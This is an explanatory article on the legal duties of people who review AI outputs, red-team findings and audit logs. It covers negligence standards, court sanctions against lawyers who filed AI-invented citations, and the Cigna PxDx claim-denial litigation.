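# Legal and professional duties of people who review AI outputs, red-team findings and audit logs

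## Who owes a duty to review, and what counts as breaking it

A duty to review is a legal or professional obligation to check what an automated system has produced or recorded. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often assign a reviewer to do this, either before or after someone else relies on the material.

Reviewers deal with three kinds of material: AI outputs, test results and audit logs. An AI output might be a chatbot's draft reply to a bank customer, which an employee reads before sending. Test results include red-team findings, which are weaknesses that people or software discover by deliberately trying to make an AI system fail. For example, a tester might get the same chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, and an engineer at the bank has to read the tester's report and decide what to do about it. Testers may also hand over an evaluation transcript, the full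 record of what a model wrote and did during a test. An audit log is a time-stamped record of actions in a computer system, which organisations keep so that someone can check them later. A hospital's log might show that a receptionist opened a neighbour's medical file at two in the morning, and a privacy officer has to spot that line among thousands of ordinary ones. Unlike the bank employee, who can stop a bad reply before it is sent, the privacy officer sees the entry after the event and can only limit the harm.

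### Four sources of the duty

A duty to review AI outputs, red-team findings or audit logs usually comes from a statute or regulation, professional rules, a contract or company policy, or negligence law. A reviewer can be subject to several of these at once. Seeing the material does not by itself create a duty to examine it.

A statute or regulation typically places the duty on an organisation, for the benefit of the public or the people its decisions affect, and a regulator enforces it with orders and fines. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent, trained staff to oversee them, as Bauer explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), many professional statutes instead place the duty on a registered individual, and a firm can provide the regulated service only through that person.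 Human checking alone does not always satisfy a regulator. Financial regulation requires automated monitoring of transactions, and in the enforcement cases against Westpac, an Australian bank, and Crown, an Australian casino group, the lack of adequate automated systems was itself the breach.

Professional bodies impose duties on their members, chiefly to protect clients, and enforce them through disciplinary proceedings. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members inspect and value property, has a detailed rule on AI that took effect on 9 March 2026. Pullinger and Rowlands set it out in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025). Whenever an AI output has a material impact on a surveying service, the surveyor or firm must decide whether the output is reliable and record that decision in writing. The record must state the assumptions behind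 the decision, each area of concern and the reason for it, anything that could lessen the concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named and suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise the record and accept responsibility for using the output. Firms that produce outputs in high volume generally need not examine each one, but they must take random samples at regular intervals and remain accountable for every output, including those that nobody read. Pullinger and Rowlands expect judges as well as disciplinary panels to take the rule into account, so it can also affect negligence claims.

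A contract creates duties that each party can enforce by suing the other. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It does not bind the courts, but judges are likely to consider it. Whittaker, a member of the statement's expert group, reports in the summary *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that contract will generally be the main way of dividing liability among the companies that build, supply and use an AI system. These companies can set the standard of performance and cap their liability.

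Company policy can create a duty to review. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, an agent (here, the employee) must comply with all lawful instructions from the principal (the employer). An employee told to read every AI summary before approving it therefore has a duty to do so. The employee owes this duty to the employer, who can enforce it by discipline or dismissal. A customer ordinarily cannot sue on an internal policy, though a lawyer may use it as evidence of what the company considered careful.

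Where there is no contract, an injured person seeks compensation mainly by suing for negligence. The claim depends on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. According to Whittaker, a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable AI model, failing to investigate it properly first, or failing to test or validate its outputs effectively.

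### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a tour operator uses an AI system to summarise its booking conditions for customers. One summary gives the deadline for free cancellation as seven days before departure, but the conditions require thirty. The employee assigned to check summaries approves this one within seconds, without opening the conditions. The customer relies on it, cancels ten days before departure and loses £900.

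To win, the customer must first show that the tour operator owed a duty of care. The relationship between a business and its paying customer will normally be enough. The next matter is the standard of care, the level of care that a court or profession expects from someone in that position. For professionals in England, courts look to what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, with help from expert witnesses and the guidance of professional bodies. US courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, which Htin applies to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. A person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

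B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that opening the conditions to check a summary costs £1.50 in staff time and that one summary in 200 contains a £900 mistake. The expected loss is £4.50 a summary, so skipping the check is negligent. Even if the reviewer's catch rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer detects) is 60 per cent, the check prevents £2.70 of expected loss, which is still more than it costs. But if the AI system improved until only one summary in 2,000 was wrong, the expected loss would fall to 45 pence, and under the formula nobody would have to check every summary. Htin sees a harder problem where the machine detects what people cannot. A doctor who must verify a tumour that shows up only as subtle correlations between pixels faces an almost infinite burden, and under the formula may not be negligent for failing to verify it.

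The standard also changes over time. Whittaker notes that once competent practitioners have adopted an AI tool, a professional may be in breach for not using it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, this creates a problem because the standard shifts towards what the tool can do, while the duty stays with a human who can supervise only a limited amount.

Breach is a failure to meet the standard. In the example, the employee approved a summary without comparing it with its source, which would be hard to call reasonable when the comparison takes a minute or two. Causation is the link between the breach and the loss. English courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach. The claim therefore fails if the customer had cancelled before reading the summary, or if the mistake was so well hidden that a careful reviewer would also have approved the summary. Where several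 careless parties each contributed to one harm, the court may instead accept that a breach "materially contributed" to it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that, according to the UK statement, there is no reason in principle not to apply this approach in AI cases.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, a passenger had booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on a chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot's answer was that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but another page of the site ruled out applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements and that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline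 owed a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused the loss. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The decision mentions no reviewer, and the duty belonged to the airline regardless of how it chose to meet it.

Customers sometimes have to do some of the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that providers of commercial chatbots warn that their systems make mistakes and recommend that users check the responses, which leaves much of the oversight to users. In English law, a user who ignores an obvious danger may recover less in damages. Mishcon de Reya give the UK statement's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route while knowing of serious hazards that another route would avoid. The passenger in *Moffatt* had no such knowledge, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should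 have to check one part of a website against another.

### The reviewer's liability and the employer's

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which includes any work the employer has assigned. In English law nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misused it. If a company has no reviewer at all, a claimant has to show that the company itself was careless, unless the company owes a duty that it cannot delegate. A hospital owes its patients such a duty, and according to Mishcon de Reya it is likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if its decision to use the tool was not negligent.

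An employee remains liable for his or her own wrongs even when the employer is vicariously liable for them. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held John Babb, a salaried surveyor at an English firm, personally liable for a valuation report he had signed for a building society. He had inspected the house in 1992 and failed to report settlement cracks adequately. The buyers paid £47,500 for it, relying on the report, from which the building society had removed his name. By the time one of them sued, the firm's sole owner was bankrupt and the trustee in bankruptcy had cancelled its professional insurance. Babb was uninsured and had to pay £14,500 plus interest. Lord Justice May and Mr Justice Wilson both considered it important that Babb had personally signed the report and given his professional qualifications. Lord Justice May also doubted that such liability is limited to people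 with formal qualifications, so reviewers who belong to no profession might also face claims.

Later courts have narrowed the case considerably. Wright Hassall's *Courts dismiss two Merrett v Babb type professional negligence claims* describes a 2014 ruling that treated it as a protection for people of modest means who buy inexpensive homes. The High Court went further in 2015, holding that individuals who advise on behalf of a firm are personally liable only if they indicated to the claimant that they would accept personal responsibility, and if it was reasonable to rely on that indication, according to Mondaq's *Bush v Summit Advances Ltd*. The tour operator's employee gave the customer no such indication and is probably safe from an English claim of this type, though the company is still responsible for its own duty. A surveyor who signs a RICS reliability decision is at greater risk,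 because the rule makes that person accept responsibility for the output and clients can ask for information about the decision. Whether this amounts to an indication to the client is an open question.

Who finally bears the cost depends on the jurisdiction. According to a US textbook from Saylor Academy, employees traditionally must reimburse an employer who has had to pay for their wrongs, unless the employer authorised the conduct. It adds that employers' insurance frequently does not cover an employee whom the claimant sues by name. California Labor Code *Section 2802* (2023) instead requires employers to indemnify employees for necessary losses that follow directly from doing their job. In *Merrett*, May supposed that a solvent English employer's insurance would normally cover its professional staff, and advised them to make sure that it did.

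### Four separate duties

"Human review" consists of at least four obligations, though people often speak of it as one. An organisation can meet one of them while breaking another.

| Duty | What it requires | A breach at the tour operator |
|---|---|---|
| To have a reviewer | The organisation assigns a competent person to the task | Software sends summaries to customers and nobody has the job of checking them |
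| To look | The reviewer examines the material | The employee approves the summary without opening the booking conditions |
| To look carefully | The reviewer applies the skill and attention that the standard of care demands | The employee skims the conditions and misses the cancellation clause |
| To act on what is found | The reviewer corrects, stops or reports the problem | The employee notices the wrong deadline and sends the summary anyway |

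The RICS rule includes all four duties. A named surveyor must make a written decision about the output, using "professional scepticism", and the firm must tell the client in writing if the output is not fit for use. Many other rules stop after the first or second duty, partly because those are easier to prove. A staff list shows whether a company had a reviewer, and a computer log can show whether that person opened the file, but there is far less evidence of how carefully they read it. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that someone was assigned to review and given some training, but is no better able than a client to verify that the person could have caught and overruled a mistake.

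What counts as review depends on the reviewer's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common classification: a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something seems wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets its objectives and reviews overall results. When an AI agent carries out a long task by itself, a person cannot approve every step. The reviewer then depends on a record of the agent's actions, and the work becomes more like reading an audit log.

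The duty to act requires the power to intervene as well as attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring combined with intervention, and stresses that an overseer must understand when to step in and have enough control to do it. Without that control, the reviewer is responsible but cannot prevent harm. Formal authority may still not be enough if, as *LAAF* (2026) cautions, the institution is unwilling to accept the consequences when a reviewer overrides the machine.

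### How review fails

Research on people and machines describes the usual failures as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without adequate checking. Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. The tour operator's employee would commit an error of commission by trusting the false deadline, and an error of omission by assuming that a summary with no warning flag is complete.

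People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they spend on a monitoring task, an effect called vigilance decrement. The privacy officer who reads hospital logs is at risk of it because nearly every line is innocent. It can affect someone who is trying hard, so it is difficult to treat as a fault.

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them. *LAAF* distinguishes "ceremonial" sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It reports that ceremonial sign-off tends to replace substantive review when reviewers have too much to read or the output is very fluent. A reviewer who rubber-stamps an output breaches the duty to examine it. A reviewer affected by automation bias or a vigilance decrement has usually examined the output, so the dispute is about whether they were careful enough.

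Htin argues that a regulator who demands a task that people cannot reliably perform is in effect demanding a breach, and that the reviewer becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system. This slightly overstates the risk in negligence, because reasonable care is a lower standard than perfect detection. A reviewer who misses what most competent colleagues would also have missed has not breached it. The argument is stronger against employers, who can foresee that people tire and defer to machines and who decide how much each reviewer has to read. Htin proposes that courts develop the law to treat a company as negligent if it has a person check a machine's output without designing the work around human limits, for instance by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Under that rule, a tour operator that gave one employee a thousand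 summaries a day could be liable for the workload itself, whether or not the employee was careless with any one summary.

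## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

Courts have enforced the duty to check AI output more often against lawyers than against any other reviewers. Typically, a lawyer asks an AI system for earlier decisions that support an argument, the system invents one (an error known as a hallucination), and the lawyer cites it in a court filing.

A lawyer's duty to check citations is unusually easy to enforce. A lawyer signs each filing, so there is little doubt about who is responsible for it. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to. The judge can also punish a false citation without proof that it caused a loss, which a negligence claim would require.

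### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, the duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, held that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on and so confirm that they exist. Sanctions range from a reprimand or a fine to the loss of the case, and the lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the filing. A judge who considers sanctions without a request from the opponent need not offer that chance, so the Second Circuit requires the judge to find bad faith rather than mere carelessness.

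Professional rules add a duty to supervise. Under the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers comply with their professional duties. Anyone who directly supervises a junior lawyer, a paralegal or other staff has a similar duty. A supervisor is also responsible for a breach they ordered, approved, or knew about in time to limit the damage.

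The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies these rules to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The opinion allows some reliance on AI. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set. Under *Park*, lawyers cannot rely on AI in this way for citations in a court filing.

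English lawyers owe a similar duty to the court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court heard two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five non-existent decisions in a housing claim against a local council. In the other, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and so must lawyers who rely on someone else's research. It told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures to ensure this. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst cases could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

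Some courts now require more than a signature. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities in them exist and the citations are accurate, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule and decided against it.

### Three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher*

A trademark dispute in the federal court for the Southern District of New York raised the question of whether software can check a lawyer's citations. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, who practised alone and represented the defendant Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claim. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, noticed that the brief cited invented cases and asked Feldman to withdraw it. Feldman promised a correction without giving a date and asked MacMull to check the new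 draft. MacMull refused and reported the errors to Judge Katherine Polk Failla.

In a February 2026 ruling in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in the brief did not exist. Feldman, the lawyer, testified that he had found cases through Google, run some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then run the brief through AI once more. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. A bar association library offered free access to Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, but he said he had not had time to go.

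Failla did not believe much of this account. She held that even if all of it were true, Feldman would still have broken Rule 11, because he had submitted cases without reading them. The three checks could not replace reading the cases, because each produced another AI output that somebody would have had to verify. Feldman also suggested that the checking software had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla rejected this as incoherent, but if true, it would have been a good reason not to trust the software.

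Under the ruling, lawyers can still use software as an aid. A program that looks up each citation in real court records can expose many invented cases, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this. A real case may not support the argument, so somebody still has to read it.

Because Failla was acting on her own initiative, she had to find bad faith. It was enough that Feldman knew his use of AI was highly likely to produce false citations and avoided finding out whether it had. US courts call this conscious avoidance, and it did not require proof that he knew the cases were false. His later conduct made it easier to establish. When Failla ordered him to explain the first brief, he attributed a quotation to a real judgment when it came from an article about that judgment. He then submitted another brief citing a non-existent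 decision involving Comcast, with a volume and page number that belonged to a criminal appeal.

Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so Affable lost without a decision on the merits. She considered whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, harmed others or corrected the errors, whether there was a pattern, and whether he was likely to repeat the errors. She gave the pattern heavy weight. Rule 11 does not let a judge fine a client for a lawyer's unfounded legal arguments, but US courts generally hold clients to what their lawyers do, so Affable suffered a much more serious loss than a fine. Its likely remedy is to sue Feldman for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) points out.

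In October 2026 Failla also awarded MacMull $38,877.59 for the work of exposing the false citations, according to the National Law Review (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10 per cent, mainly because Feldman had limited means. Feldman objected that the work had been unnecessary, and Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report an opponent's false citations.

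Judges may be more lenient when the error comes from an established legal database. In January 2026 a federal court in California refused to sanction a lawyer whose non-existent citation came from Bloomberg Law, finding neither recklessness nor bad faith, according to Damien Charlotin's online database of such cases. But in *United States v. Farris* (2026), where a lawyer had used a Westlaw AI product, the Sixth Circuit warned that tools from trusted legal companies also make errors.

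### When several lawyers share the review

Several lawyers often work on the same filing, but a second reviewer improves the chance of catching an error only if they check for it. In many of these cases, each lawyer assumed that someone else had checked.

Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* covers *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which an Illinois court in December 2025 ordered a law firm of about 440 lawyers to pay $50,000 and an individual lawyer to pay $10,000. A partner with eleven years' experience had used ChatGPT to write part of a brief and had not verified the case it supplied. Other partners reviewed her work, as she knew they would, but the lead lawyer did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. The firm's policy required anyone who used AI to check its output meticulously, which left the checking to the partner who had used ChatGPT.

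The lead lawyer argued that only one of the brief's 58 citations was false. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places where a cited case did not support what the brief attributed to it, as well as AI errors in two earlier filings. The court considered the misconduct most serious after the lawyers who filed the brief had had time to find and disclose all the errors.

Every lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, even one who played little part in the work. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers had signed filings that contained invented quotations and a non-existent case. The lead lawyer had never looked at them. The local lawyer in Kansas received the drafts on the day they were due, read them in full and noticed nothing suspicious. He did not look up the citations because he trusted the colleagues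 who wrote them. The court found that all five had broken Rule 11, although it released one from further sanctions and set the others' penalties according to their roles. The local lawyer needed to compare the quotations with their sources, since an invented quotation can look exactly like a real one and a closer reading of the drafts would probably not have helped him.

US courts generally require a lawyer from another state to work with one admitted locally, so local lawyers often share responsibility for briefs written by others. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, as Keckley (2026) reports. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. An Oregon judge was stricter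 in March 2026, ordering a local lawyer to pay 15 per cent of $94,704.38 in costs and fees, or about $14,200, for failing to take a meaningful part in the case. An out-of-state colleague had filed a brief with more than 20 fake citations and quotations, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026).

A reviewer who finds invented citations may still fail to keep them out of court. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had removed the invented authorities from an AI draft, but the court had received the uncorrected version. Hopkins argues in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that organisations should tie each approval to a specific version of a document so that they can see any later change.

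Such a record would also help a judge decide whether to believe the explanation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a US government lawyer blamed invented quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they had come from an AI system. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally breached his duty to be candid with the court.

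Opposing lawyers can also catch false citations. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), a lawyer cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation, all copied from another brief. The Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer, because the errors were unintentional, the lawyer was contrite, and the false authorities supported a legal standard that nobody disputed. It added that the opposing lawyer's failure to notice the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", according to National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). The court did not impose a duty to audit an opponent's citations, but the fee award in *Flycatcher* gives lawyers a financial reason to do so.

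Courts also make these mistakes. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a federal judge in Mississippi whose restraining order cited a non-existent appeal decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used generative AI and that the judge maintained the errors were merely clerical.

### Illness, deadlines and delegation

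Many of the lawyers who filed invented citations were short of time or help. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases decided by early October 2025 and found that 90 per cent of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, illness, caring responsibilities and unreliable colleagues as pressures on such lawyers. But small firms are very common in the United States, so the figure does not show that their lawyers make this mistake more often than others.

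The lawyer in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission* said that he had serious health problems when he filed his brief in November 2024, believed he could get no more extensions, and had left some of the research to his staff. After finding few relevant cases in Westlaw and Lexis, the staff searched the web and copied invented ones into the brief. Nobody verified them before filing. The lawyer later reported that Google's AI search, when asked, described many of the cases as real. The account comes from The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations*.

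The brief contained at least 15 invented cases and nine invented quotations. In an earlier case, the Oregon Court of Appeals had set penalties of $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation, which would have made the total at least $16,500. The court reduced it to $10,000 because the lawyer had responded before it published those rates, explained in detail what had happened and introduced new office procedures. It did not cite illness as a reason. It criticised him for doing nothing about the errors for seven months after the opposing lawyer pointed them out. Nobody had told him that he could not have another extension of the deadline, and the court considered the point irrelevant to his decision to file false citations.

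Other courts have been similarly unsympathetic. Failla held that lack of time did not excuse Feldman, because a lawyer who cannot verify a citation should leave it out. In the Kansas case, the main author's mother and aunt were in hospital when he filed the briefs, and both later died. He accepted that this did not excuse him, and the court noted that the lawyers had not asked for more time. Checking citations is very different from watching a log for rare events, which makes these rulings less harsh than they may seem. A lawyer decides how many cases to cite and can check them one at a time, so a tired lawyer can cite fewer.

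Lawyers do share out citation checking in practice, but delegating it is not a defence for the lawyer who signs the filing. Richard Rollo, who chaired the AI subcommittee of a large Delaware firm, used an AI tool to help draft a brief and left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. After the other side complained of false quotations, he filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered him to pay $2,500 in November 2026 but did not penalise the firm. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes another New York case, in which a lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers that he had neither written nor reviewed. The judge found that he had abandoned duties under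 Rule 11 that he could not delegate.

Courts have often given more weight to whether lawyers were honest once the error was found than to why it happened. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations and evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*). The court said that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty. The Ninth Circuit made a similar comment in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) when it fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

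### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An entry may record only a warning. The database listed 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

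Most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill counted the US entries on 12 October 2026, when there were 1,492:

| US entries on 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026 to 12 October | 361 |

About 20 entries in Charlotin's database involve neither lawyers nor people representing themselves, one involves both, and one of the lawyers' entries has no date. Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, though many of their entries record only a warning.

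The UK has far fewer known cases. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Cases have continued since *Ayinde*. In November, more than a year after that judgment, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court, and that two judges had called her explanation "unsatisfactory" (quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, 2026).

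### Whether sanctions deter

Charlotin counted 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, not to sanctions.

Part of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. Subtracting the quarterly figures from the total leaves about 940 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's count at only about 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 of the older cases later, and the figures for recent quarters will probably rise too. The overall decline also does not establish that lawyers in particular have become more careful, since the US entries for lawyers in 2026 had already passed the total for 2025 by October.

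Other evidence that sanctions deter lawyers is weak. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, and another court had sanctioned the Illinois partner who used ChatGPT. Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the 158 US lawyer entries with a dollar amount, and only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. Judges also disagree about when to punish. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. But lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly, so the number of cases could rise even if the threat of sanctions made each lawyer more careful.

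The database contains only errors that somebody noticed and a court then discussed. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This is not the error rate of filings prepared with AI, because nobody knows how many of the 40 million cases involved AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The database also cannot show how often lawyers catch invented cases, because a case that a lawyer finds and deletes before filing leaves no public record.

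Undetected errors may also be becoming more common relative to detected ones. The Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, which *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes as difficult to discover. Checking whether a cited case exists catches invented cases but misses false descriptions of real ones. The number of recorded incidents could therefore fall while judges were reading just as much false law. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to compare every citation in a random sample of filings with its source, including citations that no opponent had challenged.

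## Insurance doctors who signed algorithmic denials

A lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for its contents. Doctors who review claims for US health insurers also sign their decisions, but patients who object to a careless signature have sued the insurer. The best-documented dispute concerns Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, whose doctors signed claim denials that software had prepared.

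US health plans generally pay only for medically necessary care. In many states, an insurer must have one of its own doctors, known as a medical director, review a claim before refusing to pay it as medically unnecessary. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records and apply medical judgement.

### How PxDx worked

In March 2023, an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff, made Cigna's PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) system widely known. Cigna had built it more than a decade earlier to save money on cheap tests. Denying a claim the usual way, with a nurse screening it and a doctor then reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay the bill.

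Under PxDx, Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses that justified each test or procedure. Software compared incoming claims with the list and sent mismatches to medical directors for denial. According to former Cigna staff, the directors signed these denials in batches without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

In 2014 Cigna added a test for nerve damage to PxDx. It had previously paid every claim for the test. Staff had estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a denial. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial.

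Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient usually needs a test to document one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so a reviewer can still make a bad decision after opening the file.

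Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers describe PxDx as a way to speed up payment for covered services. They say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna also argues that PxDx never stopped anyone from getting care, because the review came after treatment, and that most patients paid nothing extra.

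### How much review the numbers allow

According to documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, so few of them could have been careful. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they would have finished 1,200, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

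Cigna's lawyers say the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but the number of denials also suggests very short reviews. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month. A doctor who spent 160 hours that month only on these claims would have had 9.6 seconds for each. At five minutes each, 60,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 31 full-time reviewers. Cigna knew about these volumes, because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

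Cigna has a reasonable argument that a doctor can apply a settled rule quickly. Its lawyers say that the coverage policies rest on published medical research, so Cigna did much of the medical thinking when it wrote them. But a general policy cannot anticipate every patient, and a doctor needs time and information to recognise an exception. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender.

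Appeals corrected few of the mistakes. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reported, when the first lawsuit began, that about 80 per cent of the denials patients appealed were overturned. If Cigna's estimate of a 5 per cent appeal rate was right, appeals reversed about 4 per cent of all PxDx denials. The share of denials that were wrong could be much higher, but it was probably below 80 per cent, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

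### The 2025 ruling in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023, partly under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employer-provided benefit plans. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) allowed part of it to continue.

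| Claim | Result for the six named plaintiffs | Reason for dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits, under ERISA | Dismissed for all six | They had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Survived for three | PxDx had not handled the other three plaintiffs' claims |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Survived for two | The same three failed, and a fourth had sued too late |

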